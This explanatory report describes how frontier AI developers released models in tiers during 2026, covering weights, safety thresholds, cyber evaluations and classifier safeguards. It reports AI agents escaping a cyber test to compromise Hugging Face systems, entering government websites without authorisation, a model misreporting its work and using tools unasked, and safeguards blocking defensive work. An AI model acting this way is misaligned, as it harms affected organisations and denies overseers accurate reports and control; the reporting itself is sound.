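# How the most capable AI models are released: access tiers and national-security controls

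## What does it mean to release an AI model in tiers?

Tiered release means offering an AI model on different terms to different groups of users. Usually, a developer sells a version with full safeguards to any paying customer (the general-access tier) and reserves a version with stronger capabilities or looser safeguards for users it has approved (the restricted tier). Safeguards are measures that limit a deployed model's behaviour, including training it to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and rules about accounts.

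Tiered release concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and above all their skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can both use that skill. In June 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the leading developers as converging on "selective access" as a way to control such models while still making money from them. Google also runs a restricted tier. Meta lets anyone download one of its large models, so it cannot limit access to that model by tier.

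### Keeping the weights or publishing them

A large language model is a very big file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the model means putting a user's text through a long series of calculations with these weights to produce a reply. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, has 816 billion weights. At one byte each, the file is roughly 816 gigabytes, which is far too big for an ordinary laptop but manageable on a server that a company could rent. In *News for Developers*, Meta invites programmers to download the model and run it with SGLang, vLLM or Apple's MLX, which are free programs for running models.

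Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers or on those of cloud companies under contract. Customers use the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text to a model over the internet and get text back, or through an app built on one. Because every request passes through machines that the provider runs, the developer can log it, screen it with a classifier (a separate model that blocks or reroutes risky requests), limit how many requests a customer sends, and close the customer's account. The developer can also replace the model with a corrected version overnight or turn it off.

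On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Google could not have suspended Gemma 4 in this way, because it is a family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People had downloaded Gemma 4 more than 150 million times by 9 June, according to *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4* (Eisinger, 2026). If Google found a serious fault in it, the company could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but those who preferred the old one would keep it.

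Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards. A classifier is separate from the model, so someone who downloads the model doesn't have to run it. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has them can weaken it by training the model further.

This loss of control by the developer is what attracts users. Google Cloud markets Gemma 4 to governments and companies that want "total control over their data, encryption, and operational environment". The June suspension gives that pitch some support. American customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of an order about foreigners, while anyone running Gemma 4 on their own machines was unaffected.

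A developer that keeps the weights may still lack a full record of how its model is used, because some customers insist that it store none of their text. Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of data from its Fable and Mythos models for safety monitoring, but eligible customers can get an exemption, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest general-access model in late 2026. The company plans to replace the exemption with automated monitoring of text that stays in the customer's own systems. OpenAI likewise offers "zero data retention" to approved API customers. Without stored text, a developer can still filter requests as they arrive and cut a customer off, but it has much less to review if it later suspects that someone spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions.

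### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

The argument about how to release a language model goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a paragraph in plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It therefore published only a small version at first, with about 120 million weights, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and others complained that secrecy kept outsiders from studying it. Meta now gives away Muse Spark Open, which is more than 500 times the size of the full GPT-2.

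OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 only delayed full access, because the company could not take back the weights it published at each stage and eventually published them all. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let people apply for access through an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach and developed a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed that developers keep control of their systems and arrange controlled interactions with them, so that people can have the safe uses without the dangerous ones. For this to work, the developer must restrict how people use the system and also prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it, which is impossible once the weights are published.

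Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model through the developer's own website), cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More closed releases help contain risk but concentrate power in the developer's hands.

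That scale mostly measures how much of a system outsiders can access. The tiers of 2026 also depend on who the outsiders are. A bank's security team and a student may send their requests through much the same API and get different answers.

### The range of options in 2026

The narrowest option is to keep a model for internal use only. The developer can watch everything its staff do with the model, limit access by job, and stop its use at any time. Outsiders learn only what the developer discloses. Theft of the weights and misuse by insiders remain possible.

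Some governments test models before release, which gives a few examiners access before any customer. According to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google entered that model, its strongest for long and complex tasks, in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release testing. As long as the examiners work on the developer's servers, the developer decides which safeguards to lift for them and can end their access afterwards. The developer may see less of what examiners do than of what customers do, because a security agency has reasons to keep its tests secret.

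The next tier consists of partners that the developer chooses. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model this way, through Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the restricted line. In early June, after organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access for two months, Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments. With so few users, the developer can give each one its own contract and end contracts individually.

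Partner access can also be just a head start. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Google gave Carbon to a group of cybersecurity defenders in late October and began the wider rollout on 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Two weeks gives defenders time to patch some software, but any protection after that has to come from the safeguards on the public version.

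In a trusted-access programme, organisations apply and the developer vets them. Anthropic has one for security teams and another for life scientists. Google has the Fairwind Program. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, each member organisation must track which employees use the model and may not share or resell access. Unlike in the general market, each request therefore comes from a traceable person at a responsible organisation, but the developer relies on the customer for part of the monitoring.

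In the general-access tier, the developer knows little about most customers beyond how they pay, so it has to restrict requests rather than people. Anthropic's filters route many cybersecurity and biology questions from Fable 5.2 to a less capable model. The developer can withdraw access narrowly by closing one account or tightening one filter for everybody, though a tighter filter will also restrict some people with honest purposes.

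Once users download open weights, the developer can't see how they use the model unless they choose to report back. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover a breach and go to court over it. Developers can move a model back and forth among all the other release options. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made wider access to such models depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and within days nobody outside the company had access. A developer can't withdraw published weights in that way, so misjudging their danger is more serious than misjudging the danger of a model offered through an API.

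### Price, safeguards and specialist models

AI companies used the word "tier" for ordinary commercial purposes long before they applied it to model releases, and they still do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, the number of requests an API customer may send depends on the customer's "usage tier". Meta's "contributor tier" gives a heavy discount to developers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Fable 5 and 5.1 are a standard part of the Max subscription, while Pro subscribers pay for them by use.

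Larger models usually cost more. Google's Gemini 4 family ranges from Hydrogen, a fast model that is free in the Gemini app, to Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Consumers had to subscribe to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. The price excludes many people, but not for safety reasons, and anyone who can pay can use every model in the family.

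Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. A customer cannot move from Fable to Mythos by paying more, as both cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it produces.

Specialist models are another kind, which developers build for a particular trade. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash for general use together with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it designed for cybersecurity researchers and offers only through Fairwind. OpenAI's range at one point included all of these kinds. 9to5Mac lists the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano alongside the restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber. Product names don't reliably show which kind a model is. Axios describes the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave to vetted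 defenders as an alternate version with fewer guardrails, which makes it a safeguard tier and not obviously a specialist model.

Whether the public and restricted products share one model matters when a safeguard fails. If they do, the public product contains the dangerous skill, and only the safeguards prevent people from using it. A separate public model that never had the specialist model's extra training lacks whatever that training added. This separation helps less when the general model is already very good, as general models now are. On a test of rediscovering software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off.

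### Who could use what in early December 2026

These terms change from month to month, so each entry below is dated. Google's terms come mainly from a company post of 2 December, Schneider's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* (2026). OpenAI's main entry covers the September terms for GPT-6 Astra, although newer versions have since been released. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help page, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers got the most powerful setting, GPT-6 Pro, while Plus subscribers got Astra only in two work and coding products. At the launch, tbreak reported that the public Astra would refuse the more advanced offensive requests. OpenAI planned broader access for defenders through its Daybreak programme. Meta's Muse agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser, launched only in the United States, with a free tier and plans at $20 and $100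 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

| Developer | Model or product | Who could use it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise subscribers; developers through the API and three large clouds | Anthropic, November |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic, November |
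| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers; developers through the API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock | OpenAI, September |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails | Vetted security researchers and organisations | Axios, June |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, in the Gemini app and Search; developers on every API tier | Schneider, December |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers; paying developers; businesses | Schneider, December |
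| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers; paying developers; businesses | Schneider, December |
| Google | Gemini for cyber | Vetted members of the Fairwind Program | Google DeepMind, November |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Anyone who downloads the weights | Eisinger, June |
| Meta | Muse agent | Users in the United States, free or by subscription | Axios, September |
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Developers | Meta, November |
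| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who downloads the weights | Meta, November |

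## Why do developers hold back their strongest models?

Developers hold back a model when they fear people will use it to do serious harm, or when it behaves in ways they can't yet control. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, because they feared the models would be used for cyberattacks. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

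### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Outside experts and government bodies help with some of the testing, but each company still writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

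Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes in detail how the company makes such a decision. Staff test several snapshots of the model from different points in training. They also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. For biology, specialists probe the model's knowledge and judgement, and Anthropic runs "uplift trials", which measure how much better people do with the model than they could have with 2023 tools. The specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

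The table gives the main biology and cyber thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

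| Developer and threshold | A model crosses it if it can: |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | significantly help attackers, such as moderately funded teams with expert backing, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
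| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
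| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, biology and other weapons of mass destruction | help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
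| Google DeepMind, cyber | help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

Under its policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and the automation of research. It tested cyber skills separately, so the table has no cyber row for Anthropic.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards before release. OpenAI requires tighter security and protections against misuse by customers for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. For models rated Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release. The post criticised OpenAI for not having worked out what those safeguards would be. At Google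 DeepMind, staff must write a "safety case" arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release.

Until February 2026, each threshold in Anthropic's policy triggered a fixed package of protections called an AI Safety Level. Version 3 of the policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about whether Mythos Preview had crossed the CB-1 threshold. It applied the protections for that threshold anyway: classifiers that block dangerous biology requests in real time, limits on who can be exempted from them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

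All three companies have promised to make any model that crosses these lines safe enough before releasing it, but none has promised never to release one. Each company decides for itself what counts as safe enough.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be much stronger than its earlier models. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

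Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company had judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel biological or chemical weapons would remain low even with a general release. Specialists found the model very good at drawing together published research but much weaker at planning anything new. Biologists with doctorates used it to construct catastrophic scenarios, and the model also produced plans by itself. All of these plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones.

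Anthropic therefore based its restriction of the model on a judgement about cyber risk, for which its policy set no threshold. The caution may well have been right, but outsiders had no published standard for judging the restriction or predicting when it would end.

The company's own cyber tests were already too easy for the model. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the model solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so Cybench can't measure how far the model's abilities exceed those tasks. It also reports that the model scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software.

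The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, ran harder tests. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds. One is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, averaged over five runs. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

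Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many steps across a network. UK AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the kind of technology that runs physical equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

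About a month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved after further training. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could partly be luck, but luck is less likely to explain the first successes on Cooling Tower.

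These tests could understate the danger because UK AISI capped each attempt in the first round at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it neared the cap. An attacker with a bigger budget could expect to get further. The tests could also overstate the danger because the networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

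The blogger thezvi feared much worse, writing in *Claude Mythos* that if anyone with a credit card could use the model, attackers would get zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. UK AISI's ranges were vulnerable by design, so results from them can't show whether that is true. In April, the evidence for it was mainly the zero-days that Anthropic itself reported.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

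In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the upper of its cyber thresholds for the first time. It was already dealing with an accident in which its AI agents broke out of a cyber test called ExploitGym and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the accident, but it was about to become the most capable model at hacking that OpenAI had built.

On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI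 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting whenever a risk cannot be ruled out is cautious, because the developer accepts delays and restrictions before the risk is confirmed.

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. If the monitors raise a top-priority alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

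By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days without being asked to find them. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI ran the V8 test with the looser safeguards meant for vetted defenders, so those scores don't show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra.

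OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the delay. It justified the release with tests of misuse and of the model's own conduct. On tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test conduct, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face accident and gave the models very hard tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

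In those tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, so about one in twelve got past its training. OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch those. It also limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. The highest danger rating in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a delay of weeks and a restricted access tier.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

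OpenAI did not give Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, even a restricted release. It had planned to launch the model in October but abandoned the launch on 28 September. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

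The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company planned to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead.

These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably do what people wanted. Vetting customers is a poor remedy for them. A bank's security team can have good intentions and a signed contract, and the model may still give it a false account of what it did to the bank's servers. The developer can instead monitor the model more closely or train it again.

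The fault was also closely related to the model's main selling point. An agent that works for hours without supervision has to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training on its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation.

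On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks later it rejected the next version because its alignment had regressed. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next, even within the same family, so a developer has to test each version. OpenAI has since applied its precautions to the whole life of a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment once customers have it.

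### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the announcement of Mythos Preview. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, described "the usual industry fanfare" and urged security teams to look past the marketing. A model too dangerous to sell makes good publicity, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Sceptics have also suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or that cheaper models could do much the same work.

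UK AISI's results partly support the comparison with cheaper models. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the "apprentice" exercises, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. Someone who wanted help with one simple task would have gained little from the new model. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on long attacks. It finished The Last Ones three times, and no earlier model had finished it.

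That lead was real but brief. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a model in the same range, although the newer Mythos checkpoint still beat it. The sceptics were right that Anthropic's model would not stay exceptional. This doesn't make the danger imaginary, but it limits what holding back one model can achieve. Defenders get a few months' head start, and its value depends on the flaws they fix in that time.

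A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as the reason for holding the model back in April, when Anthropic sold no public version. It doesn't explain the later tiers well, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same. A company that was only rationing computing power would have little reason to vet the buyers of one model while selling the other to anyone who pays.

The companies' statements are weak evidence of whether they hold models back for publicity. In August, just before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Either message might appeal to investors. UK AISI, which had no investors to attract, found a large jump in ability on tests it had designed itself. OpenAI's actions are also informative because they were expensive. It halted training runs, and in September it gave up a nearly finished product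 for unflattering reasons, including that the model misled its users.

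## How can one model be both a public and a restricted product?

In each version, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. When a customer asks Fable about a sensitive subject, classifiers can stop it from answering and pass the request to a weaker model. For approved Mythos customers, Anthropic relaxes some of those classifiers.

The two products perform almost identically on most work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is much wider in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 performed about as well there as Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable model that took over its blocked requests.

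The same weights can support more than two products, because Anthropic can change the safeguards for each group of customers instead of training a new model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described a version for cyber defenders without the cyber safeguards, and a planned version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Since September, any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan has also been able to use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, which scans the company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review.

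### What happens to a request

Classifiers check each message sent to Fable in the Claude app. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, for example by uploading a report that contains attack code.

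Anthropic has to run these checks on every request, so they need to be fast. On the cheaper Claude Opus 5, cyber screening has two stages, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. First, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe flags something, a second model trained for the job judges the request and the answer. Most requests don't need the second check. Fable's classifiers can also cut off an answer after it has begun.

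A classifier can't determine why someone is asking about a software flaw. Anthropic therefore blocks clearly harmful cyber requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If a user gets slightly past the classifier's boundary, the requests that get through are likely to be the harmless ones in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into ones to allow, monitor or block.

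The next step depends on the subject. The table shows the arrangement for all Fable models in late 2026.

| Subject | Examples of what the classifiers look for | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design | Opus 5 answers |
| Development of frontier AI | Systems for training a model on many machines; design of AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
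| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its hidden thinking | Nobody answers |

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's reasoning to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A rival could use distillation to copy much of Fable's ability and then release the copy without safeguards. The classifiers for AI development have a similar purpose, because Anthropic worries that Fable could speed up other developers who take fewer precautions, although it is unsure how serious this risk is.

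After a fallback, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifiers again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged conversation then pauses, and they can rephrase the request. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

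In the API, by contrast, Fable responds to a flagged request with only a code giving the reason it stopped, unless the developer has set up a fallback in advance. Without a fallback, a program that works through hundreds of steps unattended could halt because of a false alarm.

To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. The charge applies to requests about biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. Cyber requests blocked at that stage are free, which suggests that the cyber classifiers block legitimate requests more often.

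### How many requests do the classifiers catch?

At the June launch, Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers were wrong.

Other measurements were higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one coding benchmark, the classifiers flagged 42% of API calls to Fable 5, compared with 5% of calls to Opus 5.

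Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions and the benchmark's 42% is a share of calls, so both can be right. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 96 are short chats of five calls each, with no flags. The other four are long coding jobs of 100 calls each, and the classifiers flag 90 calls in each job. Then 4% of sessions involve a fallback, but the classifiers flag 360 of the 880 calls, or 41%. In a long coding job, one suspicious passage can set off the classifiers many times, because each new call usually includes the earlier conversation.

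The mix of work also matters. Anthropic's average covers all Fable users, including those who wanted help with a spreadsheet or a letter. A coding benchmark contains only programming, and debugging often looks like a search for exploitable flaws.

The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the same benchmark is mainly due to Fable 5's stricter classifiers, and neither explanation above accounts for it. The gap is close to what Anthropic predicted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, where the company expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's.

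People in the affected fields noticed the safeguards much more than the average suggests. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one person's initial testing, but all the work was defensive. When the engineer Addy Osmani asked for a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data, his request was downgraded. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune (2026) reported.

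The fallbacks also made independent testing harder. An evaluator could count Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable's score, which measured what customers would get, or count each flagged task as a failure. Neither score measured what the underlying model could do, and outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5 because it had no public release.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic originally did not tell users when its safeguard against AI development was active. If the classifiers flagged what looked like an attempt to build a frontier model, Anthropic made Fable less effective. A user whose code failed could not tell whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the 319-page system card, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Willison (2026), drew attention to the passage.

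After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to a visible fallback. The system card records the change on 11 June, two days after launch. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber safeguards before restoring the model on 1 July. It trained a new classifier against the technique described in the bypass report that preceded the export controls. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

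The opposite happened with biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It was cautious because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research, and because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training on the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

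In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts on the changes, and used the new rules to produce training data for a new classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could now explain a patient's lab results or help a student with homework. It still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research. Drug developers' questions mostly fall in the areas that remained blocked, so the 85% reduction is a poor measure of how much the change helped them.

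Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the biology safeguards but loosened one cyber rule so that every customer could ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic said the new safeguards caused fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The company kept a wide safety margin because the underlying model had become better at hacking. Fable 5.2 followed in November with the same fallback system, and Anthropic still advises users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity.

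### How hard are the safeguards to break?

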